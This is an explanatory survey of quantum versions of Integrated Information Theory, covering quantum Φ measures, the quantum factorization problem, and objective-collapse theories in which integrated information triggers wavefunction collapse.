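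A cut through the network destroys the concept of every group with members on both sides, and there are at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such groups. At t = π/4, Φ is therefore at least (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)/4, which proves without simulation that Φ grows exponentially with n.

The proof relies only on the fact that the qubits flip together, which is an ordinary correlation, not entanglement. Classical IIT's rule of multiplying the separate units' probabilities would remove this correlation. Every group of two or more qubits would then have a φ of zero, and the network's Φ would also be zero. The network therefore counts as maximally integrated only if one drops this rule.

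The result also depends on the starting state. The even-or-odd interaction is diagonal in the |0⟩ and |1⟩ basis, so by the general rule Φ is zero if every qubit starts in |0⟩. The simulations of two-body interactions started with every qubit in |0⟩, so the two kinds of interaction weren't compared from the same starting state.

### How good is the evidence for polynomial growth?

The evidence for two-body interactions comes from simulations at five network sizes, which Zanardi and colleagues describe as preliminary. They used an interaction that lets two qubits exchange a 0 and a 1, and saw the same behaviour in another standard model of magnetism. An exponential curve through the ring's fitted values at three and seven qubits would be only about 19% lower at five qubits than the fitted value there. Simulating larger networks would settle the matter, but the calculation at seven qubits already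 takes about 2.4 million comparisons for each of 63 cuts. Each added qubit multiplies the number of comparisons by about nine.

The choice of time step also favours slow growth. In these simulations, the step gets shorter as the total interaction strength increases. Two-body interactions add up as the network grows, so larger networks have less time to evolve, while the all-qubit interaction has the same strength at every size. This may partly explain why connecting every pair gives a lower Φ at seven qubits than connecting only neighbours.

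Low integration has some theoretical support. When interactions are local, influence spreads through a network at a limited speed, called the Lieb–Robinson velocity. Zanardi and colleagues prove that a mechanism's φ over a distant purview is exponentially small until that influence has had time to arrive. They do not prove that Φ must therefore grow slowly.

### Random evolution

They also considered unitary evolutions chosen completely at random. A typical one entangles the whole network so thoroughly that any small part looks like noise. Their formula implies that a mechanism's cause-effect information over a single qubit, averaged over random evolutions, is at most about 0.04 in a network of 10 qubits and 0.0012 in a network of 20. The maximum possible value is 0.5. They comment that entanglement seems to play a "negative" role here, the opposite of its role in the static pair.

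However, the bound applies only to small purviews. The same evolution keeps the state of the whole network pure, so the information over the whole network is nearly maximal. A random evolution could well have a large Φ that comes from large purviews.

### Why locality matters

The phases matter for physics only if nature contains the interactions that produce them. In *Quantum states far from the energy eigenstates of any local Hamiltonian*, Haselgrove expects the interactions in real systems to involve two bodies at a time, or occasionally three. For example, electric forces act between pairs of charges. No known fundamental force depends on whether an even or odd number of particles in a large collection are in some state.

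Random evolutions are unrealistic for a related reason. *Quantum simulation of time-dependent Hamiltonians and the convenient illusion of Hilbert space* proves that local interactions can reach only an exponentially small fraction of a large system's possible states in any reasonable time, even if the interactions change over time. By contrast, *Complexity is not Enough for Randomness* (2024) points out that nonlocal interactions can connect any two states quickly.

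If the simulated trend holds, matter governed by two-body forces would normally be in the low-integration phase, with a Φ far below the maximum for its size. But this conclusion depends on the length of a time step. An engineer can build the all-qubit interaction on seven qubits from 12 CNOT gates and one rotation of a single qubit. If the whole sequence counts as one update, the network is in the holistic phase. If each gate counts as an update, a CNOT acts on only two of the seven qubits, and Φ is zero when the qubits are in independent states. The quantum version therefore shares IIT's problem of choosing a time step, and it has no rule of its own for choosing one.

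### Limits of the construction

Zanardi and colleagues stress that their extension isn't unique and that exploring alternatives is one of the main tasks ahead. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023), in *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism*, object that the extension doesn't give the same results as classical IIT for essentially classical systems. Others have nonetheless built on it. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020) presents it as one case of a general scheme, and *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021) draws on it for a theory in which consciousness collapses quantum states.

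The construction covers only non-relativistic systems with a finite number of basis states, so it doesn't provide the quantum field version that Barrett's argument seems to require. A single mode of the electromagnetic field, meaning one pattern of vibration at one frequency, can contain any number of photons, so it has infinitely many basis states. It has no maximally mixed state, for the same reason that there is no uniform distribution over the whole numbers. The construction uses that state as noise in both the repertoires and the cuts, so it can't be applied to the mode as it stands. Capping the number of photons would make the calculation possible, but Φ could then depend on the cap.

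## Albantakis, Prentner and Durham's quantum measure and its link to classical IIT

IIT chooses a grain by comparing scores for the same piece of matter at every level of description, and the finest known levels are quantum. The comparison makes sense only if the quantum score agrees with the classical one wherever both apply. The 2018 quantum version fails this condition. In 2023 Larissa Albantakis, a member of Tononi's department in Wisconsin, worked with Robert Prentner and the physicist Ian Durham on a version meant to satisfy it. *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism* starts from IIT 4.0 and translates one part of it, the integrated information φ of a single mechanism, into quantum terms.

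In their *Reply to Rourk* (2023), Albantakis, Prentner and Durham explain that the quantum processes they want to compare with neural interactions are those same interactions, described in much finer detail. They don't suggest that consciousness depends on quantum effects.

### Correlations from a shared input

The 2018 version leaves out a step called causal marginalization. The COPY-XOR gate, a small classical circuit, illustrates this step. It takes two bits, A and B, and outputs two bits, C and D. C is a copy of A. D is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. The input (1,0) therefore gives (1,1).

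On its own, B should have no effect. It has no connection to C, and although it helps determine D, someone who knows B but not A can't predict D better than chance. But suppose B is 0 and we use ordinary averaging over A, with 0 and 1 equally likely. C and D then both equal A, so the output is (0,0) or (1,1), each with a probability of 1/2 instead of the 1/4 expected by chance. IIT's formula would give B a value of ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 0.5 ibits for a correlation that comes entirely from A.

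Causal marginalization removes this correlation by giving each output its own independent random copy of A. All four output combinations then have probability 1/4, and B's score is zero. In practice, this means calculating each output's probabilities separately and multiplying them. The 2025 revision of IIT by Mayner and colleagues still includes this step.

Zanardi and colleagues dropped the multiplication because it would erase entanglement. But a CNOT gate acts on |0⟩ and |1⟩ exactly as a COPY-XOR gate acts on bits, so their version gives the target qubit alone an integrated effect of 1/2 on the two outputs together. When both qubits start in |1⟩, this spurious effect accounts for half of the CNOT's Φ of 1/2 under their definitions.

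### Entangled groups stay whole

Albantakis and colleagues restore the multiplication, but only between groups of qubits that aren't entangled with each other. They find the finest grouping under which the joint state is a mixture of states with no entanglement between groups, then multiply the groups' density matrices and leave each group intact.

For example, in an equal mixture of |00⟩ and |11⟩, each qubit alone is maximally mixed, but the two always match. Neither |00⟩ nor |11⟩ is entangled, so the rule separates the qubits and the correlation disappears. The rule keeps the qubits together in the Bell state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, because no mixture of unentangled states can produce it.

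Finding the right grouping is hard. An exact test for entanglement exists for two qubits, but detecting every form of it in larger mixed states is an open problem. The published code handles two or three qubits.

The rule also makes scores jump. Suppose noise degrades a Bell state, so that the pair is in that state with weight w and maximally mixed with weight 1 − w. Entanglement disappears when w falls to 1/3. Just above 1/3, the pair counts as a whole and carries about 0.5 ibits of intrinsic information. At 1/3, the rule splits the pair and the value drops to zero, although the physical state has barely changed. A theory that identifies this structure with experience would need to explain why such a small change has such a large effect.

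### The quantum intrinsic difference

The classical formula p × log₂(p / q) compares two probabilities for one state. Density matrices need something more, because two of them may not share a set of basis states. Let ρ be a density matrix with eigenstates |i⟩ and probabilities pᵢ, and σ another with eigenstates |j⟩ and probabilities qⱼ. The quantum intrinsic difference is

QID(ρ‖σ) = maxᵢ pᵢ × (log₂ pᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₂ qⱼ),

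where Pᵢⱼ is the chance that a measurement on a system in state |j⟩ would find it in |i⟩. If the two matrices share their eigenstates, this reduces to the classical formula.

For a mechanism's effect, σ is the maximally mixed state, so the formula becomes p × log₂(p × d), where p is the largest eigenvalue of ρ and d is the number of basis states. A qubit in a pure state scores 1 ibit, and a pair in a pure state scores 2. If one qubit is pure and the other maximally mixed, the pair's largest eigenvalue is 1/2 and its score is 0.5 ibits. Quantum relative entropy, the standard measure, would give 1 bit for the same pair.

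This penalty for including a random unit is deliberate. In *Mechanism Integrated Information*, Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021) showed that only the classical formula satisfies three properties based on IIT's postulates. One of these properties requires information to rise when a purview gains a fully determined unit and fall when it gains a fully random one. Albantakis and colleagues construct the quantum formula by analogy and don't prove that it is unique.

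The rest follows IIT 4.0, and the highest-scoring eigenstate is the mechanism's cause or effect. If several eigenstates tie, the mechanism specifies the whole space they span, which can include entangled states.

### One gate, four inputs

Albantakis and colleagues applied the measure to a CNOT gate with control A and target B. In the table, + and − stand for the superpositions |+⟩ and |−⟩.

| Input (A, B) | Output | What has an irreducible effect |
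|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | A alone and the pair, 1 ibit each |
| −, + | −, + | B alone and the pair, 1 ibit each |
| 0, + | 0, + | A alone and B alone, 1 ibit each |
| +, 0 | Bell state | The pair only, 2 ibits |

With the input 10, the results exactly match those for the classical COPY-XOR gate. A determines C, which gives 1 ibit. The two inputs together determine both outputs, which gives 2 ibits, but A alone accounts for 1 of these, so the irreducible part is 1 ibit.

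The causes also match those in classical IIT. If D is 1, A and B must have differed, which leaves two of the four possible inputs and gives D a cause of 0.5 ibits. The 2018 version lacks this agreement.

The second row has no classical counterpart. When the qubits start in |+⟩ or |−⟩, a CNOT changes the control according to the state of the target, so the two exchange roles. A wiring diagram showing influence only from A to D would omit this effect. In the third row, the gate leaves this state unchanged, and the analysis finds two separate qubits.

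In the last row, neither input qubit has any effect on its own, and neither output qubit specifies a cause. All 2 ibits belong to the pair. The classical rule would multiply the separate qubits' density matrices, giving the maximally mixed state and a score of zero, so this case needs the exception for entangled groups.

### Three entangled qubits

The same analysis can describe a state's internal structure if the evolution does nothing. Albantakis and colleagues compared two entangled states of three qubits:

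GHZ = (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2

W = (|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩)/√3

In the GHZ state, any two qubits considered without the third are a mixture of 00 and 11, and the rule discards the correlation between them. Only the full set of three qubits specifies anything, and its score under the definitions is 3 ibits.

The W state has constraints at every order. Each qubit has a 2/3 chance of being 0, a constraint of about 0.28 ibits, and any two qubits remain entangled when the third is ignored. Describing the three qubits only as a whole would miss the difference between the two states, since both are pure. This analysis could be useful in quantum information theory even to someone with no interest in consciousness.

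Albantakis, Prentner and Durham's measure of causation only partly solves the 2018 version's problem with static correlations. Two classical bits that match now score zero, but a Bell pair on which nothing acts still scores 2 ibits. Albantakis and colleagues call such values constraints of the state on itself and accept that entangled subsystems could add to a system's cause-effect structure without any causal interaction.

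This fits badly with how IIT's proponents usually explain the theory. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) explains that Shannon information requires only a correlation between two things, while integrated information requires cause-effect power and is zero for causally independent units.

Physicists have other ways to measure quantum influence. *Measuring unconventional causal structures in monitored dynamics* (2026) tests whether any unitary operation in one region changes the result of any measurement in another. An idle Bell pair shows no such influence. IIT's proponents could reply that the pair is one indivisible unit acting on itself, but its φ comes from partitioning the pair and counting the entanglement this destroys, which would be an odd way to treat an indivisible unit.

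### Past and future

In the 2018 version, Φ stays the same if the evolution runs backwards. The 2023 version doesn't have this symmetry, even for reversible evolution.

A CNOT gate is its own inverse, so reversing its transition from (1,0) to (1,1) gives another CNOT transition, from (1,1) to (1,0). In the original transition, D is an output and specifies a cause of 0.5 ibits over A and B. In the reversed one, D is an input and, on its own, has no effect on A and B. The value of the same relationship therefore depends on which direction of time is treated as forward.

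The difference comes from assuming that units are independent given the past, but not given the future. People ordinarily think about causes this way. Two lamps on one switch go on and off together, but two switches don't become correlated because they will later control the same lamp. Any method that discards correlations due to shared inputs but keeps the link between joint causes will treat past and future differently.

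Fundamental physics gives little support for this asymmetry. With minor exceptions, its laws work equally well in both directions of time, and a complete description of an isolated system at one moment fixes its past as well as its future. The direction of causation might come from the way experimenters intervene, or from the highly ordered state of the early universe. The 2026 framework for measuring influence allows experiments that keep only the runs with a chosen final result. A later operation can then change the statistics of earlier measurements, because it changes which runs the experimenter keeps.

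Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that physicists and philosophers disagree about whether causation has a fundamental role in physics. IIT can't ignore this dispute as easily as most theories of consciousness can, because it defines physical existence as cause-effect power. If causes and effects appear only in large-scale descriptions, IIT's smallest units would have no cause-effect power from which to build anything else. IIT's operational definition, based on manipulating and observing, avoids some of this difficulty, but it relies on an experimenter who already acts in one direction of time.

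Critics have also objected that IIT makes experience depend on transitions that never happen, since its transition table covers every possible state. Albantakis and colleagues answer that an evolution operator in quantum mechanics also covers every possible state, and that IIT uses the table only as a complete description of the dynamics. This is a fair defence of the table, but it doesn't cover the next step, in which the calculation replaces part of the system with noise that wasn't actually present.

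### Measurement and the missing cause

For unitary evolution, one finds the causes of a state by running the evolution backwards. Measurement isn't unitary, so one can't use this method to find the causes of a state that follows a measurement. One can still calculate the effects of a state before a measurement, as a mixture of the possible results.

If someone measures a qubit and finds |0⟩, its earlier state could have been anything except exactly |1⟩. For an irreversible classical gate, IIT handles this kind of uncertainty with Bayes' rule, assuming all past states were equally likely. A qubit has infinitely many possible past states, and Albantakis and colleagues know of no method for assigning them probabilities.

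The classical rule of treating all states equally doesn't carry over to a qubit. If the qubit was equally likely to be in |0⟩ or |1⟩, finding |0⟩ means that it was certainly in |0⟩, which gives 1 ibit of cause information. If every superposition was equally likely, the average earlier state is only two-thirds |0⟩, which gives about 0.28 ibits. Both assumptions correspond to the same density matrix, the maximally mixed state, so the rule doesn't determine which one to use.

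The answer also depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. A measurement result contains almost no information about its cause if the state collapses at random, but it could contain much more if hidden variables determine every result. Since φ is the smaller of the cause and effect values, a cause value near zero would make φ nearly zero, however large the effect value was. Albantakis and colleagues point out that this could help IIT, because it would make quantum systems poor substrates for consciousness and allow larger units, such as neurons, to have the highest values.

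The many-worlds interpretation avoids collapse by keeping every result, each in its own branch of the quantum state. The evolution is then always unitary and the causes are well defined. But the calculation applies to the whole state, so any conscious entity it identified would extend across the branches, whereas a person remembers only one result. One could run the calculation inside a single branch, but Albantakis and colleagues see no principled reason for a fundamental theory of consciousness to do that.

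### Which quantum systems could be conscious?

The 2023 measure doesn't include φs, so it can't identify conscious systems. Albantakis and colleagues think it could in principle be extended to φs and Φ, but two conceptual problems have to be addressed first.

Classical IIT starts from a specific state, but a qubit entangled with its surroundings has a mixed state even if an observer knows everything about it. Albantakis and colleagues leave open whether IIT's analysis can start from a mixed state. If it can't, hardly any small piece of warm matter could be a conscious system, because collisions and stray radiation constantly entangle it with its environment. If it can, IIT has to relax its requirement for a specific state or explain in what sense a mixture is specific.

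A positive φs requires feedback, and feedback requires a unit that is still the same unit after it updates. This is easy to accept for a neuron or a transistor but less obvious for a qubit. If two qubits swap states, one could equally say that they traded places and kept their states. On the first description, they influence each other, and the classical counterpart has a φs of 2 ibits in the 2022 version of the theory. On the second, each influences only itself, and the pair's φs is zero. If the qubits are separate devices on a chip, their locations determine which description applies. Identical particles such as electrons don't have permanent labels, so the choice can be arbitrary. The values also depend on how one divides a quantum system into subsystems.

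### Reversible physics and the AND gate

Unitary gates are reversible, but an AND gate isn't, since an output of 0 could have come from three different inputs. A quantum circuit can still compute AND with a Toffoli gate, which flips a third qubit if the first two are both |1⟩. If the third qubit starts in |0⟩, its final value is the AND of the first two. Helper qubits like this are called ancillas.

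The ancilla changes the causal structure. When both inputs to a classical AND gate are 1, they jointly raise the probability of an output of 1 from 1/4 to 1, which gives 2 ibits of intrinsic information. In the Toffoli gate, the ancilla lies outside the mechanism formed by the same two inputs, so the analysis replaces it with noise. The third qubit then ends up as 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the inputs are, so the two inputs have no effect on it. They affect it only if the mechanism also includes the ancilla.

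Ignoring the ancilla would bring in the viewpoint of an outside observer, which IIT forbids. Albantakis and colleagues add that one usually can't treat the ancilla as a fixed background condition either. It changes during the calculation, and resetting it to |0⟩ for the next step is irreversible.

Under IIT, machines with the same behaviour can have very different structures, as with Findlay and colleagues' four-unit target and the computer that simulates it. The difficulty with the AND gate is more fundamental because the quantum and classical descriptions are supposed to apply to the same object.

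A transistor circuit loses information only when it is described at the circuit level. When a gate's output falls from 0.7 volts to zero, charge flows to ground and the energy becomes heat. For an output with a capacitance of one femtofarad, this energy is about 85,000 times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. In principle, the electrons and the vibrating crystal still contain a record of the earlier voltage, but it is far too scrambled for anyone to read. They play the role of an enormous number of ancillas.

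To derive the on/off behaviour from microphysics, one has to average over all of these electrons and vibrations. An engineer can do this because only the voltages matter for the design. In IIT, the reason for averaging can't depend on anyone's purposes, so one has to show that the averaged description has a higher φs than the full one.

In the earlier test of a memory cell, on/off units scored higher than voltages read to the nearest millivolt. That result can't settle this question, because the test started from voltages that already behave irreversibly. Extending the comparison to the quantum level would require a quantum φs, cause repertoires for irreversible processes and a way to build classical units from quantum ones.

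Albantakis and colleagues suggest two approaches to building classical units. One is to group parts of a quantum circuit into larger units and hide their internal workings. The other is to explain mathematically how well-defined probabilities emerge from quantum evolution. They call the CNOT gate exceptional because its quantum and classical forms have the same causal structure. For most logic operations, the two measures don't yet apply to enough of the same systems to test IIT's prediction that larger units can have more integrated information than the smaller units that compose them.

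### Since 2023

Rourk (2023), in *Comment on Albantakis et al*, asked for an extension to hybrid mechanisms in the brain. His example is the hypothesis that electrons tunnelling through the protein ferritin help large dopamine neurons select actions. He argued that a model of this process would be effectively continuous at the scale of the brain.

Albantakis and colleagues answered that the variables he described, such as neurons and electrons, already seem discrete, and they encouraged him to build a small model. They added that IIT's use of discrete units reflects the theory's commitment to explaining everything through manipulation and observation, and isn't just a simplification. The quantum measure therefore doesn't extend IIT to continuous fields.

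Their reply also says the formalism applies to completely positive, trace-preserving maps in general, which include irreversible processes. This is true for effects, but the 2023 paper gives a formula for causes only when the evolution is unitary, and calculating φ requires both causes and effects.

Nobody appears to have extended the measure to φs. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, cites only the 2018 and 2023 papers as formal extensions of IIT to quantum computational systems. Other recent papers take different approaches. Zaghi (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for Integrating Awareness into Relational Quantum Dynamics (RQD)*, treats every quantum interaction as an act of awareness and uses Φ as a heuristic weight, but gives no quantum procedure for calculating it. *More on quantum measuring systems and the holographic principle* (2024)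 applies IIT to a coarse-grained system of discrete elements. *What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer* (2026) adapts a rival theory to closed quantum systems. In that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

Anyone who attempts a quantum φs will have to choose which version of IIT 4.0 to translate. The cap in the 2025 revision reduces φs to zero whenever the next state is certain. Under unitary evolution a pure state has exactly one next state, so a direct translation of the cap would give zero for every isolated quantum system in a pure state, however entangled it is.

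## Dividing a quantum world into systems, and integrated information in collapse theories

Both quantum versions of IIT start with a list of qubits, but quantum mechanics doesn't supply that list. An isolated system has a state and a Hamiltonian, which represents the system's energy and determines how the state changes. Neither specifies how to divide the system into separate parts.

In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, Tegmark (2014) uses the term "quantum factorization problem" for the puzzle of why people experience the world as divided into systems in one particular way when other divisions are equally valid mathematically. One of his examples is light. Physicists can divide the electromagnetic field into regions of space, in which case light carries information from one region to another. They can also divide it into waves of different lengths, each of which oscillates independently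 and passes no information to the others. People experience only the division into regions of space.

Tegmark hopes that a physical definition of a conscious observer would pick out the right division. He treats consciousness as a state of matter, like solid or liquid, and conjectures that conscious matter must meet four conditions. It must store a lot of information (the information principle) and process it (the dynamics principle). It must also be largely independent of the rest of the world (the independence principle) and must not consist of nearly independent parts (the integration principle).

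### One pair of qubits, divided in two ways

Tegmark measures integration by mutual information, the entropy of the parts added together minus the entropy of the whole. When two qubits are in the Bell state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, each qubit alone is maximally mixed and has 1 bit of entropy, while the pair has none. Their mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits, the maximum for two qubits.

The same pair can also be described by two other properties, parity and sign. Every state of two qubits is a combination of four Bell states, (|00⟩ ± |11⟩)/√2 and (|01⟩ ± |10⟩)/√2. Each Bell state has a parity (the qubits match or differ) and a sign (plus or minus). Parity and sign have two values each, so each works as a qubit, and together they describe the pair as completely as the original qubits do. The original state has matching parity and a plus sign. Because both are definite, the mutual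 information between them is zero.

Conversely, if the first qubit is in |+⟩ and the second in |0⟩, the original qubits are independent, but parity and sign are maximally entangled.

IIT's operational test of existence is whether something can be manipulated and observed. This test doesn't exclude parity and sign, even if they seem artificial, because an experimenter with access to both qubits can set and measure each of them.

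Classical units have the same problem. We can describe the copying pair by A and P instead of A and B, where P is 0 if A and B match and 1 if they differ. Swapping A and B doesn't change whether they match, so P keeps its value, while A's next value depends on both A and P. In this description, influence runs only from P to A, and φs falls from 2 ibits under the 2022 formula to zero. IIT's proponents could object that A and P overlap, since P is partly about A, but this objection holds only if A and B are already the smallest units.

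### How much integration a physical system can hold

Tegmark began with classical bits and kept the division into bits fixed. He defined integrated information as the mutual information across whichever cut makes it smallest. This measure differs from IIT's Φ because it depends on the probabilities of the system's states at one moment, not on the probabilities of transitions between them.

Redundancy makes this number large. If eight bits are restricted to 16 well-chosen patterns out of the possible 256, any five bits determine the other three, so the two groups have 3 bits of mutual information. For long strings of n bits, Tegmark found that a randomly chosen set of patterns gives about n/2 bits of integration, which is close to the maximum. A brain of 10¹¹ neurons organised like this would have about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits. But its wiring would have to encode the list of permitted patterns, and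 the number of bits needed for that list has more than ten billion digits.

A more realistic model integrates far less information. In a Hopfield network, a standard model of memory, neurons influence one another in pairs and the activity settles into one of a set of stored patterns. With the usual learning rule, n neurons can store at most about 0.14n patterns. Integrated information can't exceed the information needed to specify which pattern the network is in, which is log₂(0.14n) bits. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is about 34 bits. Tegmark gives 37, which is log₂ n without the factor of 0.14.

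He calls the gap between this figure and the apparent richness of experience the integration paradox. The brain may use a cleverer code, or the definition may need another principle. People may also be conscious of less than they think, and he cites estimates that they are aware of only 10 to 50 of the 10 million bits that reach the brain from the senses each second.

The paradox is less of a problem for IIT than it seems. The Hopfield figure includes only information about which memory the network has settled into, and a working brain doesn't stay in a stored pattern. IIT's Φ can also exceed the number of bits in the state. The six-unit lattice, for example, has a Φ of 6,747.

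The quantum result is more damaging, because if any division is allowed, as with parity and sign, every pure state has zero integration. There is always a division that makes it a product of independent parts. Mixed states can have slightly more integration. A theorem by Jevtic, Jennings and Rudolph implies that finding it only requires comparing different arrangements of the density matrix's eigenvalues. For two qubits, integration is highest when three of the four basis states are equally likely and the fourth is excluded. Each qubit then has an entropy of 0.918 bits and the pair has log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, so the integration is 2 × 0.918 − 1.585 ≈ 0.25 bits.

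Tegmark found no quantum state of any size with a higher value, but he searched numerically and did not prove that none exists. The highest value falls as the system grows, to about 0.04 bits for 20 qubits cut in half.

Tegmark minimises integrated information over divisions, whereas IIT's exclusion postulate might suggest choosing the division with the highest value. Maximising is no better for a pure state considered on its own, because a change of division can make any pure state look like any other. For two qubits, the lowest value is therefore always zero and the highest is always 2 bits. Something other than the state must determine the right division.

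### Looking for the division in the dynamics

To divide a system into parts, Tegmark split its Hamiltonian into a term for each part and a term for their interaction, and searched for the division with the weakest interaction. This works well if the only candidates are groups of particles. In a deuterium atom, the interaction energy between the nucleus and the electron is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the energy inside the nucleus, so the method identifies the two as nearly separate objects without anyone specifying them in advance.

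Dividing the world into its most independent parts fails if every division is allowed. Tegmark proved that the interaction between parts is always weakest when they are defined by the energy levels of the whole system. States of definite energy don't change, and the remaining interactions push each part towards such a state, so the world would consist of highly independent parts in which nothing ever happens.

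Tegmark therefore combines independence with dynamics and calls the combination autonomy. An object can interact strongly with its surroundings and still evolve predictably if the surroundings in effect measure a property that already has a nearly definite value. For example, collisions with air molecules constantly measure a bowling ball's position without making its path unpredictable. In Tegmark's worked example, autonomy grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

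This doesn't solve the factorization problem, as he acknowledges. The best division depends on the state, because a clock is a separate system only in the region where it is. If the clock is in a superposition of two places, there is no single best division. The most useful clue may be that the known laws of physics connect only neighbouring points in space, a simplicity that almost any division not based on location would destroy. IIT could therefore require its units to be local. That would exclude waves spread across a room, but it might not exclude the parity of two adjacent bits, which is nearly as local as the bits themselves.

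### Distance from independence

Other researchers take the subsystems as given and measure how far their joint state is from one in which they are independent. *Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse* (Kremnizer and Ranchin, 2014) uses the quantum relative entropy between the state and the product of its parts' separate states, minimised over ways of dividing the system. For a division into two parts, this equals the mutual information. The paper's definition allows any decomposition into subsystems, which by Tegmark's argument would give zero for every pure state, but its examples use three fixed qubits. It correctly reports 2 bits for the GHZ state, but gives 1.17 for the W state, where the formula yields about 1.84.

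Zaghi (2025), in *Integrated Information in Relational Quantum Dynamics (RQD)*, replaces relative entropy with the quantum Jensen–Shannon divergence. If ρ is the state, σ the product of its parts' states and S the entropy, this is

S((ρ + σ)/2) − ½S(ρ) − ½S(σ).

It never exceeds 1 bit, and its square root behaves as a true distance. The table gives values in bits for two qubits.

| State | Relative entropy, qubits fixed | Jensen–Shannon, qubits fixed | Mutual information, any division |
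|---|---|---|---|
| Bell state | 2 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 00 or 11, equally likely | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 00, 01 or 10, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Zaghi also states, incorrectly, that no physical process can increase his Φ. A CNOT gate turns the independent qubits |+⟩ and |0⟩ into a Bell state and raises Φ from 0 to 0.55. His proof compares ρ with a product state after the same process has acted on both, but the process may have entangled the product state. The statement holds for processes that act on each subsystem separately.

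Zaghi suggests using the measure to map which groups of qubits in a quantum computer are most strongly correlated. It could be useful there because the engineers have already chosen the qubits. But it ignores dynamics, so an idle Bell pair scores the same as one whose qubits are interacting, which is a drawback for a measure of consciousness.

### Integrated information as the trigger for collapse

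Standard quantum mechanics has two rules for how a state changes. Left alone, it evolves smoothly and deterministically. When someone measures it, it collapses at random to one of the possible results, with probabilities given by the squared sizes of their weights (the Born rule). The theory doesn't define measurement. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that consciousness causes collapse, but he had no formula like the one IIT offers for determining which systems are conscious.

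In some earlier theories, collapse happens spontaneously, and faster for objects with more particles or more mass. Kremnizer and Ranchin keep this framework but replace size with integrated information. They add terms to the usual equation of motion that push a system towards a definite position. The strength of these terms depends on the system's integrated information and is zero when the integrated information is zero. Kremnizer and Ranchin leave the exact dependence to experiment, and think the idea is worth testing even if integrated information has nothing to do with consciousness.

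But their measure can't exceed 2 bits for any system of qubits, because one can always divide the system by splitting off a single qubit, which shares at most 2 bits of mutual information with the rest. A Bell pair already reaches that limit. If the collapse rate depended only on this number, a million qubits could collapse no faster than a Bell pair, which laboratories routinely keep intact. IIT corrects for this bias towards small pieces when it selects a partition, but Kremnizer and Ranchin's formula doesn't. They allow that a better measure might replace it.

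Okon and Sebastián proposed a different mechanism in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018). In their model, Φ determines both whether a system collapses and what it collapses to, so a superposition of different amounts of Φ is unstable. In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, the philosophers David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen object that someone looking at a screen that is in a superposition of blue and green would enter a superposition of seeing blue and seeing green. The two experiences could easily have the same Φ, in which case the superposition would not collapse.

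Chalmers and McQueen instead make the whole structure of experience resist superposition. They use the "Q-shape" of IIT 3.0, the set of all a system's cause and effect repertoires with their φ values, and take its quantum form from Zanardi and colleagues. A simplified version of their equation, with a single feature Q of the Q-shape, is

dψ = [−iH dt + √λ (Q − ⟨Q⟩) dW − ½λ (Q − ⟨Q⟩)² dt] ψ.

Here ψ is the quantum state, H the Hamiltonian, ⟨Q⟩ the average of Q in that state, dW a small random fluctuation and λ a constant that sets the speed of collapse. If Q has a definite value, the terms containing Q − ⟨Q⟩ vanish and only ordinary evolution remains. Otherwise the weights in the superposition fluctuate until one is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0.

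The physicist Philip Pearle, who developed this kind of collapse theory, compared the process to two gamblers with $60 and $40 who bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one has no money left. The gambler who starts with $60 wins 60% of the time. In the same way, each possible result occurs with the probability given by the Born rule.

### Why consciousness can't forbid superpositions altogether

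A simpler theory would ban superpositions of conscious states completely. Chalmers and McQueen show that the quantum Zeno effect rules this out. A quantum system must pass through superpositions of two distinct states to get from one to the other. Suppose a qubit, left alone, would rotate from |0⟩ to |1⟩ in one second. If someone measures it ten times at equal intervals during that second, the chance of finding it in |0⟩ every time is 78%. With 100 measurements the chance is 98%, and with continuous measurement the qubit never leaves |0⟩.

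An absolute ban on superpositions of states of consciousness would act like continuous measurement, which keeps the measured state from changing. Nobody could wake from a nap, and a universe that began without consciousness would never acquire any.

Pearle's gradual collapse avoids this by letting superpositions exist for a while. Collapse has to be slow enough for experience to change and fast enough for measurements to have definite results. But people would then spend much of their time in small superpositions of experiences, which Chalmers and McQueen consider a significant drawback. They say it is far from clear what such a state would be like. They are exploring the theory and don't endorse it.

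In the 2026 version of their paper, McQueen and colleagues identify a further difficulty. Superpositions of very different experiences should collapse quickly, and superpositions of similar ones slowly. With one collapse term, the theory assigns each experience a single number, and the collapse rate depends on the difference between the numbers. Three experiences that all differ equally from one another would need to be three points on a line that are all the same distance apart, which is impossible. A second term adds a second dimension, where the points can form an equilateral triangle, but richer sets of experiences need many more terms.

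Chalmers and McQueen's formula has 2²ⁿ⁺¹(2ⁿ − 1) terms for n binary units, which is 96 for a pair and more than 2 billion for ten. Switching to IIT 4.0 doesn't help, because the number of relations also grows very quickly, from 60 in one published three-unit system to more than 13,000 in a five-unit one. The theory is still well defined, but it loses much of its appeal as a simple law of nature.

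### Tests on quantum computers

A popular account in Nautilus describes an experiment that would compare a dust mote with a bacterium of the same size and mass. If integrated information drives collapse, the bacterium should resist superposition more than the dust mote. Small quantum circuits are easier to control and could in principle be used to test the collapse theory, because IIT assigns some consciousness even to a pair of units.

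One candidate is the quantum Fredkin gate, which swaps two qubits if a control qubit is |1⟩ and leaves them unchanged if it is |0⟩. With the control in a superposition, the pair is in a superposition of swapped and not swapped. Physicists built such a gate in 2016, and the superposition survived. Chalmers and McQueen don't count this as a refutation, because influence seems to run only one way through the gate, so its Φ is probably zero. They suggest using trapped ions instead, with feedback inside the quantum system.

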